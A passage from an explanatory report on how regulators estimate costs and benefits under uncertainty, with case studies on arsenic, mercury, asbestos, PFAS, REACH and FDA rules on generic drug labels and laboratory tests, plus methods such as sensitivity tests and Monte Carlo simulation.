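The range of 21 to 30 deaths is also much narrower than the evidence supports. It accounts for uncertainty about how much arsenic the Taiwanese got from their food and how many of those with bladder cancer died of it, but not for the largest uncertainty, which was the shape of the dose-response curve.

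### A net loss of $190 million

Jason Burnett and Robert Hahn, of the AEI-Brookings Joint Center for Regulatory Studies, published a rival estimate in the magazine *Regulation* (2001). They accepted EPA's costs, which they rounded to $210 million, and started from a figure of 28 lives saved a year. They then made three changes:

- They doubled the number of lives to allow for the diseases EPA had not quantified.
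- They divided it by five, because the body can metabolise about 80 percent of the arsenic it takes in at low doses.
- They assumed that the benefits arrive 20 years late and discounted them at 7 percent, with an allowance for rising incomes. This cut the value of each life saved from $6.1 million to $1.8 million.

The result was 11 lives saved a year, worth $20 million, for a net loss of $190 million. Across their five scenarios, the rule saved between 5.5 and 110 lives, and its costs always exceeded its benefits, though by only $10 million in the most favourable scenario.

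Burnett and Hahn admitted that they had no strong basis for several of these numbers, and said scientists had been reluctant to supply better ones. The division by five seems especially weak because it assumes that metabolised arsenic is harmless. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reported later that year that some of the intermediate products of arsenic metabolism are toxic.

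They also argued that the rule would probably kill more people than it saved, because households with higher water bills have less to spend on their own health and safety. The abstract of their longer paper, *EPA's Arsenic Rule*, puts the net loss at about ten lives a year. This figure seems to assume that every $15 million in costs leads to one death, so $210 million leads to 14, and that the 11 lives saved in the future, discounted like money, count as only about 3. Without discounting, the net loss would be about 3 lives, well within the error of the estimate.

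### Three reviews and the same limit

By then the rule had become the first big environmental dispute of George W. Bush's presidency. His administration delayed it in March 2001 and again in May, though water companies still had to comply by 2006. Sunstein cites an April national survey in which 56 percent of Americans disapproved of the delay and 34 percent approved. In July EPA asked for comments on limits of 3, 5, 10 and 20 micrograms, and it commissioned three expert reviews.

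The National Research Council's *Arsenic in Drinking Water* (2001) reviewed the toxicology. It endorsed using the Taiwanese data and found that poor diet did not explain the Taiwanese villagers' cancers. It agreed that the biology could not settle whether the dose-response curve was straight. But arsenic affected cells in the laboratory at concentrations below those in the urine of people who drank mildly contaminated water, so any threshold was probably too low to matter for Americans.

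The council's estimates of cancer risk were higher than before. HealthDay's *Arsenic Risk in Drinking Water Heightens* reports that its chairman, Robert Goyer, attributed this to different assumptions and mathematical models. For example, the council compared the villagers with people elsewhere in Taiwan, while EPA had compared villagers with one another. The estimates also depended on which study the council used. It estimated the level of arsenic that gives 1 percent of people lung cancer at 33 to 94 micrograms per litre from the Taiwanese data, and at 5 to 27 from a study in Chile. The highest of these figures is about 19 times the lowest.

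The National Drinking Water Advisory Council reviewed the costs and found EPA's estimate credible given the constraints. The water industry's trade association had predicted $600 million a year, about three times EPA's estimate, partly because it expected more wells to need treatment and waste handling to cost more. Household costs also varied widely with the size of the water system. Among customers whose water needed treatment, EPA expected annual household bills to rise by $327 in the smallest systems and 86 cents in the largest.

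The third review, the EPA Science Advisory Board's *Arsenic Rule Benefits Analysis* (2001), found some errors that overstated the rule's benefits and others that understated them. EPA's main estimate assumed that cancer risk falls to its new level as soon as the water improves, so the board called it an upper bound. But the board also thought EPA could have estimated deaths from heart disease, diabetes, high blood pressure and skin cancer, and possibly from several other diseases.

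The board also objected to how EPA had tested the effect of delay. EPA tried lags of 5, 10 and 20 years and assumed no benefit until the lag ended, but in reality risk would fall gradually. With a 20-year lag and a 7 percent discount rate, EPA's method keeps 26 percent of a benefit's value. If the risk instead falls steadily over the 20 years and then stays down, the benefit keeps about 55 percent. Burnett and Hahn also assumed no benefit until the end of the lag, so a gradual decline would roughly double their $20 million estimate, which would still be far below the cost.

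On 31 October 2001, EPA announced that the limit would be 10 micrograms. Congress then barred it from spending money on further delay. The reviews had strengthened the evidence for a limit below 50 but had not shown that 10 was the best choice.

Later evidence suggests that the original benefit estimate was too low. In January 2025, EPA raised its standard measure of arsenic's potency as a cause of cancer, the slope factor, from 1.5 to 32, as Meyers, Griffin and Lynch (2025), in *Inorganic Arsenic Human Health Toxicity Update*, reported. The old figure came from skin cancer and was not the one used in the 2001 rule, so the benefits do not simply rise 21-fold. But at the new value, an 80-kilogram adult who drinks 2.5 litres a day at the legal limit has a lifetime cancer risk of about 1 in 100. In 2001 EPA had put the average risk for exposed people under the new limit at no more than 3 in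 10,000. (The two figures are not quite comparable, because slope factors are meant to err on the high side.)

Heart disease, which EPA did not quantify in 2001, may matter as much as cancer. A 2024 study by Danielle Medgyesi and colleagues found a 20 percent higher risk of heart disease among people whose water averaged 5 to 10 micrograms of arsenic per liter, according to *Even at Low Levels, Arsenic in Drinking Water Could Raise Heart Risks*. An association like this can have other causes, but heart disease is so common that even a small true effect would add many deaths to the total.

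### Zero to 112 lives

Sunstein reviewed the same evidence in 2001 and found that reasonable assumptions could put the rule's benefits anywhere from 0 to 112 lives a year, and from $0 to $560 million. The figure of 112 lives matches Burnett and Hahn's high case, in which they multiplied 28 lives by four. The range is not a probability distribution, and Sunstein thought agencies might often be unable to say which parts of such a range are more likely. Sunstein saw "no obviously right decision" and thought courts should have upheld either the 10-microgram limit or a much weaker one.

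Two other law professors replied in the same journal. Lisa Heinzerling, in *Markets for Arsenic* (2002), took the episode as evidence against cost-benefit analysis, which had quantified a few effects and obscured the rest. Thomas McGarity, in *Professor Sunstein's Fuzzy Math* (2002), thought figures this uncertain were a poor basis for setting limits. He has long preferred standards based on what the available technology can achieve. The Center for Progressive Reform, a group of scholars who favour stronger regulation, later described Sunstein's article as a how-to manual for manipulating the numbers. Sunstein had intended something similar, offering lawyers on both sides "a kind of primer" on challenging such analyses.

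Sunstein argued that the analysis is still worth doing when it can't determine the outcome, because it shows where reasonable people disagree and why. Without it, officials and the public tend to fall back on the intuition that arsenic is a poison and should not be in water at all. He also wanted agencies to be free to limit treatment to the places where it does the most good, and to report whether poor people gain or lose.

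Each side seems partly right. The analysis helped rule out limits of 3 and 5 micrograms, because their costs exceeded even EPA's high estimates of the benefits it had counted. It was much less useful for choosing between 10 and 20. A standard based on technology doesn't avoid the problem either. EPA judged that large water systems could feasibly reach 3 micrograms, but someone still had to decide whether that was worth an extra $500 million a year.

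### Mercury from power plants

For arsenic the estimates differed mostly because of what nobody knew. For mercury they differed mostly because of what the analysts counted.

Coal contains traces of mercury. When power plants burn it, some of the mercury ends up in lakes and seas, where bacteria turn it into a form that builds up in fish. In 2011 EPA estimated that its new limits on power plants would cost $9.6 billion a year and yield about $5 million in benefits from lower mercury exposure. Masur and Posner (2016) put the ratio of costs to these benefits at 1,920 to 1 in *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation under Uncertainty*.

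The $5 million covered only mercury's effect on the IQ of children whose mothers, while pregnant, ate freshwater fish caught by recreational anglers. EPA estimated that the limits would save about 500 IQ points a year across some 240,000 children, and valued each point at roughly $10,000 based on its effect on lifetime earnings.

EPA's dollar estimate of the harm from mercury left out ocean fish, the source of most of the mercury Americans eat. It also left out heart disease, effects on memory and behaviour, damage to the immune system, and harm to wildlife. Masur and Posner note that EPA discussed these effects at length and cited studies of them but gave them no dollar value. They think an agency in this position should make a reasoned guess and correct it as evidence comes in.

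Two academic studies suggest how large the missing effects could be. In 2010 Glenn Rice and colleagues estimated that cutting Americans' mercury intake by 10 percent would be worth about $860 million a year, about 80 percent of it from fewer fatal heart attacks. In 2016 Amanda Giang and Noelle Selin included both ocean fish and heart disease in their analysis, and estimated that the power plant limits would bring about $147 billion in lifetime benefits to people affected by 2050. That is a few billion dollars a year, or several hundred times EPA's figure.

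These larger numbers are very uncertain because researchers disagree about whether mercury causes heart attacks at ordinary levels of exposure. Giang and Selin also studied the Minamata Convention, a global treaty on mercury, and their estimates of its benefits to Americans ranged from $1.4 billion to $575 billion. EPA's $5 million was probably far too low, but the evidence doesn't show whether the true figure is closer to $100 million or $4 billion.

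The main argument for the rule was that it would reduce fine-particle pollution, rather than mercury. The equipment that removes mercury and other toxic metals also cuts emissions of fine particles and the gases that form them, and EPA expected this to prevent 4,200 to 11,000 early deaths a year. It valued these co-benefits at $37 billion to $90 billion. The rule's estimated benefits far exceed its costs when these co-benefits are counted and fall far short when they are not.

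The government has since changed its position repeatedly:

- In 2015 the Supreme Court held in *Michigan v. EPA* that the agency should have considered cost before deciding to regulate. EPA did so in 2016 and confirmed its decision.
- In 2020, under Donald Trump, it compared costs of $7.4 billion to $9.6 billion with mercury benefits of $4 million to $6 million, gave the co-benefits little weight, and concluded that regulation had not been "appropriate". It left the limits in force.
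- In 2023, under Joe Biden, it reinstated the original finding, and in 2024 it tightened some of the limits.
- In early 2026, under Trump again, it repealed the 2024 changes.

The 2020 and 2023 reversals depended little on new toxicology. EPA had nearly the same estimates of mercury's effect on children's IQ both times, but it changed the weight it gave to other considerations. Meanwhile, the power plants had installed the equipment for less than EPA had predicted. In 2026, EPA decided to stop assigning a dollar value to the health effects of fine particles, which removes the co-benefits from such comparisons.

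### Asbestos and industrial solvents

Few doubt that asbestos causes cancer, but it is hard to estimate how many people a ban would still protect. In 1989 EPA banned most products containing asbestos and estimated that this would prevent about 200 cancer cases, or 148 after discounting, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. These totals combined products with very different costs per life saved. By EPA's figures, banning asbestos shingles would cost $72 million to $106 million per life saved.

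In 1991 a federal appeals court struck down most of EPA's asbestos ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. EPA had counted effects only up to 2000 and treated later effects as unquantified benefits. Asbestos products last for decades and the cancers take decades to appear, so this choice probably left a large part of the benefit out of the estimate.

In March 2024 EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that American companies still imported. The main users were chlorine factories, and EPA expected that converting them to other methods would require roughly $3 billion in investment. The cancer benefits that EPA could monetize came to only a few thousand dollars a year.

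The benefit EPA counted is tiny because few workers still handled raw asbestos, and the rule didn't cover the old insulation and tiles that expose many more people. It also can't be compared directly with the investment, which is a one-off sum. Much of that investment would have happened anyway as old factories closed or modernised, and the newer methods use less electricity. Under a 2016 law, EPA has to decide whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk without considering cost, so the tiny benefit did not prevent the ban. In 2025 EPA said it would reconsider the rule, but it dropped the idea within weeks.

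In 2024, EPA restricted several industrial solvents, including methylene chloride and trichloroethylene, without usable dose-response curves for many of their harms other than cancer. For trichloroethylene, it put a dollar value on the cancers avoided but not on damage to the immune system or the fetal heart, and the benefits it could value were smaller than the costs.

### PFAS: a balance of less than a million dollars

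PFAS are a large family of long-lasting synthetic chemicals used in non-stick pans, firefighting foam and waterproof clothing. In April 2024 EPA limited six of them in drinking water. For the two best known, PFOA and PFOS, it set the limit at 4 parts per trillion, about as low as laboratories can reliably measure.

| Analysis | Discount rate | Yearly benefits | Yearly costs | Net benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
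| 2023 proposal | 3% | $1,233 million | $772 million | +$461 million |
| 2023 proposal | 7% | $908 million | $1,205 million | −$297 million |
| 2024 final rule | 2% | $1,549.4 million | $1,548.6 million | +$0.8 million |

A net benefit of $0.8 million on a rule costing $1.5 billion is effectively zero, and a small change in the assumptions could reverse its sign. EPA had more human evidence than it had for arsenic in 2001, and it put a dollar value on heart attacks, strokes, kidney cancer and low birth weight. It still left out other effects, including those on the immune system and the liver. The water industry again predicted higher costs, roughly twice EPA's figure or more.

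In May 2025 EPA announced that it would keep the limits for PFOA and PFOS, give water systems until 2031 instead of 2029 to meet them, and withdraw the limits for the other four chemicals. It later asked a federal appeals court to strike down those four limits, and in January 2026 the court declined to do so before hearing the full case.

### REACH: the forecasts that could be checked

The European Union's REACH law, which took effect in 2007, requires companies to register the chemicals they make or import and to supply safety data. It also lets the EU restrict the most dangerous ones. Nobody could estimate the law's benefits chemical by chemical, because its purpose was to find out which chemicals were harmful.

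In 2003 the European Commission made a top-down estimate of the health benefits of REACH. It assumed that chemicals cause about 1 percent of all disease in Europe and that REACH would prevent a tenth of that. This gave 4,500 fewer deaths a year and a benefit of €50 billion over 30 years. The Commission chose the one-tenth figure only as an illustration, so the estimate could easily be several times too high or too low.

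The cost forecasts were even further apart. The Commission expected direct costs to the chemical industry of €2.3 billion over 11 years, and €2.8 billion to €5.2 billion once it included the companies that use chemicals. A 2002 study of an earlier version of the plan, by the consultancy Arthur D. Little for German industry, had three scenarios, in which German output fell by 0.4, 2.4 and 6.4 percent. In the middle scenario, Germany alone would have lost roughly €50 billion a year and 900,000 jobs.

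The first registration deadline, in 2010, cost companies about €2.1 billion, according to a later estimate for the Commission, and two more deadlines followed. The official forecast was therefore too low, but it had the right order of magnitude. The losses that German industry feared did not appear, partly because the industry study had assessed a stricter plan than the one the EU passed.

The benefits are harder to check, because most of the cancers that REACH might prevent would not have appeared yet. In 2021 the EU's chemicals agency estimated that recent restrictions under the law would bring health benefits of about €2.1 billion a year at a cost of €0.5 billion, but this was another forecast based on the same kinds of curves.

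### Missing science or a choice about what to count

Two estimates may be far apart because the science is missing, in which case research could narrow the gap. But if the analysts would still disagree when they knew all the facts, the gap comes from a choice about what to count or how to value it, and more toxicology won't narrow it.

EPA's arsenic benefit estimate of about $170 million is 8.5 times Burnett and Hahn's $20 million. The dose-response curve accounts for a factor of 5 and the treatment of time for a factor of 3.4, while the allowance for other diseases halves the gap (5 × 3.4 ÷ 2 = 8.5). The factor of 5 comes from missing science, and the factor of 3.4 comes partly from missing science and partly from a choice, since nobody knew how long cancer rates would take to fall but the 7 percent discount rate was chosen.

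Someone who accepts every figure in the 2011 mercury analysis can still report benefits of either $5 million or tens of billions, depending almost entirely on whether they choose to count co-benefits. The gap between $5 million and a few billion for mercury itself is harder to classify, because it depends both on the scientific question of whether mercury causes heart attacks and on EPA's decision to leave out heart attacks and ocean fish.

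Agencies usually leave an effect unquantified at first because the science is missing. Leaving it out of the total gives it a value of zero, which is often a worse choice than a rough guess. EPA could have avoided some of the zeros in its arsenic analysis even in 2001, as shown by the Science Advisory Board's list of diseases that the agency could have estimated.

The board also advised agencies to report the result for each set of assumptions, not only the highest and lowest results, because readers may assume that everything in between is equally likely. For arsenic, that would mean a table with one column for each plausible curve and one row for each decision about which diseases to include and how to discount them. Readers could then see how much the range of 0 to 112 lives might narrow with better science.

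## Counting compliance costs, delay and lost innovation: drugs and medical tests

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to estimate costs and benefits when it writes general rules about drugs and medical tests. It doesn't write a regulatory impact analysis when it approves a drug, because an approval is a licence for one product rather than a rule. FDA decides whether to approve a drug by weighing its medical risks against its medical benefits, without putting a monetary value on either.

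Companies know what they pay their staff, so the staff cost of complying with a rule seems easier to estimate than deaths from arsenic. A rule can also expose companies to lawsuits, drive products off the market, or keep new ones from patients for years. Estimates that include such costs can be thousands of times larger than estimates that leave them out.

### Generic drug labels: $4,237 or $4 billion

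A generic drug has to carry the same label as the brand-name drug it copies. When a brand-name company learns of a new danger, it can add a warning at once and get FDA's approval afterwards, but a generic company generally has to wait until the brand-name label changes. In *Pliva v. Mensing* (2011) the Supreme Court held that patients therefore cannot usually sue a generic company for failing to warn them. In November 2013 FDA proposed to let generic companies add warnings on their own, which would have exposed them to such lawsuits again.

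In the Federal Register notice (2013), FDA estimated the net cost to society at $4,237 to $25,852 a year. It gave no figure for the benefits, nor did it do so in a 2015 food safety rule. Three months after the notice, the generic drug industry's trade association released a study in which the economist Alex Brill, of the consultancy Matrix Global Advisors, estimated the cost at $4 billion a year, about 155,000 to 940,000 times FDA's estimate.

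| Item | FDA, per year | Industry study, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Generic companies notify brand-name companies of new warnings | $107–$6,272 | No figure |
| Generic companies check FDA's web page | $21–$411 | No figure |
| Brand-name companies check FDA's web page | $3,847 | No figure |
| Brand-name companies review the notices | $262–$15,322 | No figure |
| Liability for failing to warn | No figure | $4 billion |
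| Companies leave the market | Not expected | Described, no figure |
| Extra safety monitoring | Assumed to happen already | Described, no figure |

The FDA column comes from the agency's preliminary analysis, *Supplemental Applications Proposing Labeling Changes for Approved Drugs and Biological Products*. FDA assumed that generic companies would start between 1 and 19.5 label changes a year. In the low estimate, 91 percent of the cost is for clerks at brand-name companies to spend half an hour checking that FDA has correctly posted each of their company's own label changes. FDA counted no cost for running the web page because it expected existing staff to do it. If more resources were needed, FDA thought the upkeep would cost $6,500 to $13,000 a year, which is more than the entire low estimate.

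FDA's treatment of lawsuits is harder to defend. The agency gave patients' unequal access to the courts as a reason for the rule, but counted no costs from lawsuits. It argued that generic companies already buy insurance against many kinds of liability, and that the overall premium would cover this one too, as it had before 2011.

Brill's $4 billion, by contrast, is almost entirely liability. Ackerman and Daniel (2015), in *The True Costs of Generic Drug Regulation*, retraced the calculation:

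- A 1993 article, using data from 1980 to 1984, found that American industry as a whole spent 0.67 percent of its sales on product liability insurance.
- Brill assumed that brand-name drug companies pay the same share today. After the pharmacy's markup, that is 0.4 percent of the retail price, or $1.16 on an average prescription of $290.
- He then assumed that generic companies would also pay $1.16 per prescription. An average generic prescription costs about $22, so its price would rise by 5.4 percent.

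The $4 billion is $1.16 multiplied by roughly 3.4 billion generic prescriptions a year. Taxpayers would pay $1.5 billion of it and private health insurers the rest, according to Gaffney (2014), *Generic Drug Industry Claims FDA's Labeling Rule will Cost $4 Billion*.

Ackerman and Daniel were working for the trial lawyers' association, whose members bring such lawsuits, but several of their objections are strong. The 0.67 percent covers every kind of product liability, including faulty design and manufacture, while the proposal affected only failure to warn. Generic drugs are also older, so doctors know more about their dangers. And if this liability cost 5.4 percent of the price, the 2011 ruling should have been a windfall for the industry. Ackerman and Daniel read the annual reports of eight large generic companies for 2011 to 2013 and found that only one, Teva, mentioned the ruling.

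Their main objection is that liability isn't a cost to society. When a company compensates an injured patient, money moves between them without adding to the injury. Economists call this a transfer and leave it out of net benefits. But lawyers, experts and insurers use real resources in moving the money. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) found that getting a dollar to the victim of a product accident takes more than a dollar in legal expenses on average, so at least half of what companies spend on liability is a real cost.

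Even if Brill's figure were twenty times too high, generic companies would spend $200 million a year, and at least $100 million of that would be a cost to society. That $100 million is about 3,900 times FDA's upper estimate and meets the threshold at which an agency must follow Circular A-4. The threat of lawsuits may also prevent injuries by giving companies more reason to warn patients early, but neither side estimated how many.

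FDA dropped the proposal in December 2018. In its *Withdrawal of Proposed Rule on Supplemental Applications Proposing Labeling Changes* (2018), FDA conceded "significant potential downsides" and noted that most economic objections concerned lawsuits, but it published no new cost estimate. According to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *FDA Withdraws Proposed Rule in Efforts to Modernize Generic Drug Labels*, FDA's leaders said they had heard that the rule might raise the price of generic drugs. FDA had never tried to estimate the cost that contributed most to the proposal's withdrawal.

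The original problem remained. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, companies had stopped selling 1,170 of the roughly 5,600 brand-name drugs that generics copy, for reasons unrelated to safety or effectiveness. No brand-name company has much reason to keep the labels on those discontinued drugs up to date.

### Laboratory tests: a benefit that fell ninefold

Hospitals and laboratories often design their own medical tests instead of buying kits from a manufacturer. FDA has had the power to regulate medical devices since 1976 but mostly left these laboratory-developed tests alone. In October 2023 it proposed to treat them like other tests, which would mean many of them needed FDA approval before patients could use them. It issued the final rule in May 2024.

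| Yearly amounts, 7% discount rate | Low | Primary | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits, 2023 proposal | $2.67 billion | $31.41 billion | $86.01 billion | 32 |
| Costs, 2023 proposal | $2.52 billion | $5.87 billion | $19.45 billion | 8 |
| Benefits, 2024 final rule | $0.99 billion | $3.51 billion | $11.10 billion | 11 |
| Costs, 2024 final rule | $0.57 billion | $1.29 billion | $3.56 billion | 6 |

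The first two rows come from FDA's *Laboratory Developed Tests Proposed Rule* and the others from FDA's *Laboratory Developed Tests Final Rule*. The primary estimate of benefits fell by a factor of nine in seven months, to near the bottom of the old range. Even in the final version, costs exceed benefits by $2.6 billion a year if benefits are at the low end and costs at the high end.

Most of the benefit was supposed to come from fewer wrong diagnoses. Nobody records how many patients die because a laboratory's own test was wrong, so FDA built the number from a chain of fractions. For cancer, the chain looked like this:

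| Step | Low | Primary | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cancer deaths linked to misdiagnosis, outside New York | 13,900 | 20,900 | 27,800 |
| Share of patients who have a laboratory test | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Share of those tests that are laboratory-developed | 3.9% | 10% | 45% |
| Share of those that are faulty | 22% | 38% | 54% |
| Share of faulty tests that lead to an avoidable error | 25% | 50% | 75% |
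| Deaths linked to avoidable errors | 27 | 360 | 4,600 |

(FDA left out New York because the state already reviews such tests. It also made later deductions, for instance for patients who would not have had treatment anyway.)

Multiplying all the low values, and then all the high ones, gives a 170-fold range. In its final analysis, FDA instead used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer randomly draws a value for each uncertain factor, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The range of likely results is much narrower because independent errors partly cancel, as with the home battery.

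But the simulation can't correct for poor inputs, and some of these are very poor. The 3.9 percent is the share of test orders at a single hospital system in Utah. The 45 percent is the share of different tests on that system's menu, which is weak evidence of how many patients get them. FDA chose 10 percent by "professional judgement". It had used 50 percent in the proposal, and this change alone cut the estimated benefits fivefold.

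The estimated share of faulty tests is based partly on COVID-19 tests that laboratories designed in a hurry in 2020, and partly on New York, where regulators initially reject 54 percent of applications. Many of those applicants are approved in the next round after supplying more information. FDA pointed out that this could include changes to the test's design, but in other cases it may only mean better paperwork. The last fraction, from 25 to 75 percent, is not based on any data.

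With the new inputs, the estimated benefit from fewer cancer deaths fell to about a fiftieth of its 2023 level. The total estimated benefit fell less because FDA added heart disease and infections, which it had not fully estimated before.

Costs fell mainly because FDA changed the policy. It decided not to require approval for most tests already on the market, for tests that New York had approved, or for tests that a hospital system makes for its own patients when nothing else meets their needs. These exemptions were also FDA's main response to laboratories' warnings that they would drop tests or close. In a survey by the Association of Pathology Chairs, 36 of 39 respondents expected fewer new tests. The sample was small and the respondents had an interest in the outcome, but they would also decide which tests to develop.

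FDA argued that a laboratory would switch to an approved test, or send its samples elsewhere, only if this cost less than applying for approval. The cost of an application is therefore a sensible upper limit on the laboratory's loss, but it doesn't account for what patients may lose. If nobody sells an approved test for a rare disease, a laboratory may save money by dropping its own test, and its patients would then lose their chance of a diagnosis.

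FDA accepted that the high cost of approval makes innovation less likely to come from small laboratories, which make up 92 percent of all laboratories and offer 24 percent of the tests. It also expected conventional manufacturers to develop more tests once laboratories could no longer copy them without going through the same review. Both effects are plausible, but FDA didn't put a dollar value on either. Its cost range of $0.57 billion to $3.56 billion therefore covers compliance but leaves out the lost value of tests that would never be developed.

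On 31 March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down the rule. The judge held that Congress had given FDA power over devices, and that a test that a laboratory designs and performs is a professional service. The court based its decision on the statute, so it did not need to judge the estimates. FDA did not appeal, and in September 2025 it restored the old wording of its regulations, so nobody will find out how many tests the rule would have improved or eliminated.

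### Peltzman and the drugs that never came

The best-known attempt to put a value on missing products concerns a law that Congress passed in 1962, long before agencies had to write impact analyses. Until then, a company had to show that a new drug was safe, and could sell it if FDA did not object within a set time. The 1962 amendments also required proof that the drug worked, and ended automatic approval. Congress acted after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies abroad. (An FDA reviewer had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law.)

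*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), by the economist Sam Peltzman, examined why American companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the amendments and about 16 a year in the eight years after. Peltzman's statistical model of the earlier period, based largely on the size of the drug market, predicted about 40 a year for the later period too, so he attributed the whole gap to the amendments.

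He then used sales and prices to estimate the consumer surplus lost on the missing drugs, meaning how much more buyers would have been willing to pay for them than they would have cost. He weighed this loss against the money patients no longer wasted on drugs that didn't work, a saving he thought was small. If useless drugs had been common before 1962, doctors should have stopped prescribing them as they learned from experience, and he saw little sign of that in the sales figures. He concluded that the amendments harmed consumers about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on all their drug purchases.

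Critics attacked both halves of the calculation. The number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962, and it also fell in countries that had not changed their laws, perhaps because chemists had already made the easier discoveries. Many of the missing drugs would have been minor variations on existing ones. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas partly addressed the first objection in 1978 by comparing the United States with Britain. Research productivity fell in both countries, but much more steeply in the United States, and they estimated that regulation had roughly doubled the cost of developing a new drug there. The amendments therefore probably did keep drugs off the market, as Peltzman argued, but did not cause the entire fall.

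Peltzman's estimate of the benefit looks weaker. In the late 1960s, expert panels reviewed more than 3,000 products introduced between 1938 and 1962, and FDA eventually classed over 1,000 of them as ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing many of these for years. Sales figures are a poor measure of a drug's value when the people who choose it can't tell whether it works. This also affects the value Peltzman put on the missing drugs. It is unclear from the evidence whether the net effect was positive or negative.

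### Faster review and its victims

A 1992 law provided a better test, because it changed the speed of review without changing the standard of proof. Companies began paying fees, FDA hired more reviewers, and the typical time to approve an ordinary new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper bound on the harm was about 56,000 years of life, which counts all the years lost to drugs that companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons.

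Congress's auditors found that companies had withdrawn 3.1 percent of the new drugs approved from 1985 to 1992 and 3.5 percent of those approved from 1993 to 2000, a difference of only about one drug. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved just before its new deadlines later had more safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. Extra staff may have sped up review with little loss of safety, while the deadlines themselves did some harm.

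The upper bound of 56,000 years may also be too low. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated that the painkiller Vioxx, on sale from 1999 to 2004, caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If a third of those patients died and each lost only five years of life, the total loss would be roughly 150,000 to 230,000 years. Faster review can account for only part of this, since Vioxx stayed on sale for four years after a large trial had pointed to the danger.

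Deaths caused by delay are usually harder to count than deaths caused by a bad drug. Suppose 100,000 people a year have a disease that kills 5 percent of them, and a new drug would cut this to 4 percent but cause fatal liver failure in 50 people. If FDA takes an extra year to approve it, 1,000 more people die of the disease, but no one can tell which of the 5,000 deaths the drug would have prevented. The 50 deaths from liver failure can be identified from medical records, and the families may sue. Officials can expect a congressional hearing to ask about these deaths but not about those caused by delay.

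An analyst can at least estimate the 1,000 from the trial that led to approval, but when a company never develops the drug, there is no trial to use. Any system of approval before release has this problem, including those that some people propose for AI models.

However, the imbalance depends on the kind of harm. Thalidomide was easy to identify as the cause of limb defects because those defects are otherwise very rare. Vioxx caused heart attacks, which are common, so its victims were nearly as hard to identify as the victims of delay. A regulator who assumes that harm from unsafe products is always easy to detect will therefore approve some of them too readily.

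### Costs to look for

When two cost estimates differ a thousandfold, an assessor should check how each treats the following items before looking at wage rates or hours of paperwork.

- Liability: Does the rule change who can sue whom? If so, the analysis should separate compensation, which is a transfer, from legal expenses, which are a real cost. Insurance premiums already cover expected payouts, so adding the two together counts the same money twice. An analysis that includes the cost of lawsuits should also include any injuries they prevent.
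- Exit from the market: Average costs can hide this. FDA expected the last two stages of the laboratory rule to account for 90 percent of the costs while affecting 3 percent of tests, so the danger was concentrated in a few products. The loss from each one is its value to users compared with the next best thing they can get, which may be nearly zero for a tenth version of a common test and very large for the only test for a rare disease.
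- Delay: If a product would bring its users $1 billion a year in benefits and the application costs its maker $1 million, a one-year delay costs a thousand times as much as the application. The analyst should subtract whatever harm the extra year of testing prevents.
- Lost learning: People discover new uses, faults and improvements by using a product, and a product that stays off the market teaches them nothing. One commenter told FDA that its rule would stop laboratories from sharing discoveries about their tests. Elsewhere in its analysis, FDA pointed out that doctors and patients often don't know which test a laboratory used, so they rarely learn which ones are bad. The value of learning therefore depends on whether anyone collects the results, and an analyst who claims a large loss should be able to name who would have done so.

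## Stating the uncertainty as ranges and probabilities, and checking them against past errors

Circular A-4 asks agencies to analyze uncertainty more thoroughly as the stakes rise. Every analysis should describe its main uncertainties in words. If those uncertainties could change the conclusion, the agency should recalculate the result under other assumptions. If yearly costs or benefits exceed $1 billion, it must estimate probabilities for the range of outcomes. The agency may also postpone a rule to collect better data, but should weigh the harm that occurs in the meantime.

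### Low and high cases, sensitivity tests and scenarios

The easiest method is to calculate a low case and a high case, which takes only two values for each input. Readers can't tell from the resulting range how likely either case is. For the home battery, the chance of a benefit above the stacked high case was about 1 in 2,000. Baxter, Raich and Dillon-Merrill (2021), in *Addressing Uncertainty in Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a paper for the US health department, warn that officials may mistake such bounds for the 5th and 95th percentiles.

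A sensitivity test changes one input at a time and holds the rest constant, as NHTSA did for fuel economy in 2025. Analysts often draw the results as a tornado diagram, a stack of horizontal bars with the longest at the top. Baxter and colleagues reproduce one from a study of protective clothing for firefighters. The clothing's expected net benefit was $13.6 million, and the longest bars were for the share of injuries and deaths it would prevent (5 to 20 percent) and its share of the market (3 to 10 percent). The longest bars show where more research would help most. But a bar's length depends on the low and high values the analyst picked, so an input looks unimportant if its range is too narrow. The diagram also can't show what happens when several inputs are wrong at once.

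Scenarios change several inputs together and suit cases where the possible futures need different models. In 2012 the US Fish and Wildlife Service proposed to protect forest habitat for the northern spotted owl, and people disagreed about how officials would apply the rule. The Service modelled three scenarios: one with little more than extra paperwork, one in which logging on federal land increased, and one in which logging fell at significant cost. It gave them equal prominence and left the decision-maker to judge which was most likely. That was honest, but without probabilities, an official may choose the scenario that suits a decision already made.

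### Monte Carlo simulation, step by step

A Monte Carlo simulation attaches probabilities to the whole range. For the home battery, it would work like this:

1. The analyst gives each uncertain input a probability distribution. For the number of people exposed, this is a lognormal curve with a median of 10 million and a 90 percent range of 3.3 million to 30 million.
2. The computer draws one value at random from each distribution. Suppose it draws 6 million people, 4 deaths per million, 10 percent of the risk removed and $12 million per death avoided.
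3. It multiplies them and records the result, which is 6 × 4 × 0.10 × $12 million = $28.8 million.
4. It repeats the draw thousands of times. The next one might be 15 million people, 3 deaths per million, 30 percent and $9 million, which gives $121.5 million. Baxter and colleagues found that federal agencies commonly use 10,000 draws.
5. It sorts the results. With 10,000 draws, the 500th and the 9,500th mark the ends of the 90 percent range. The average of all the results is the mean, and the share of them above the rule's cost is the chance that the rule pays for itself.

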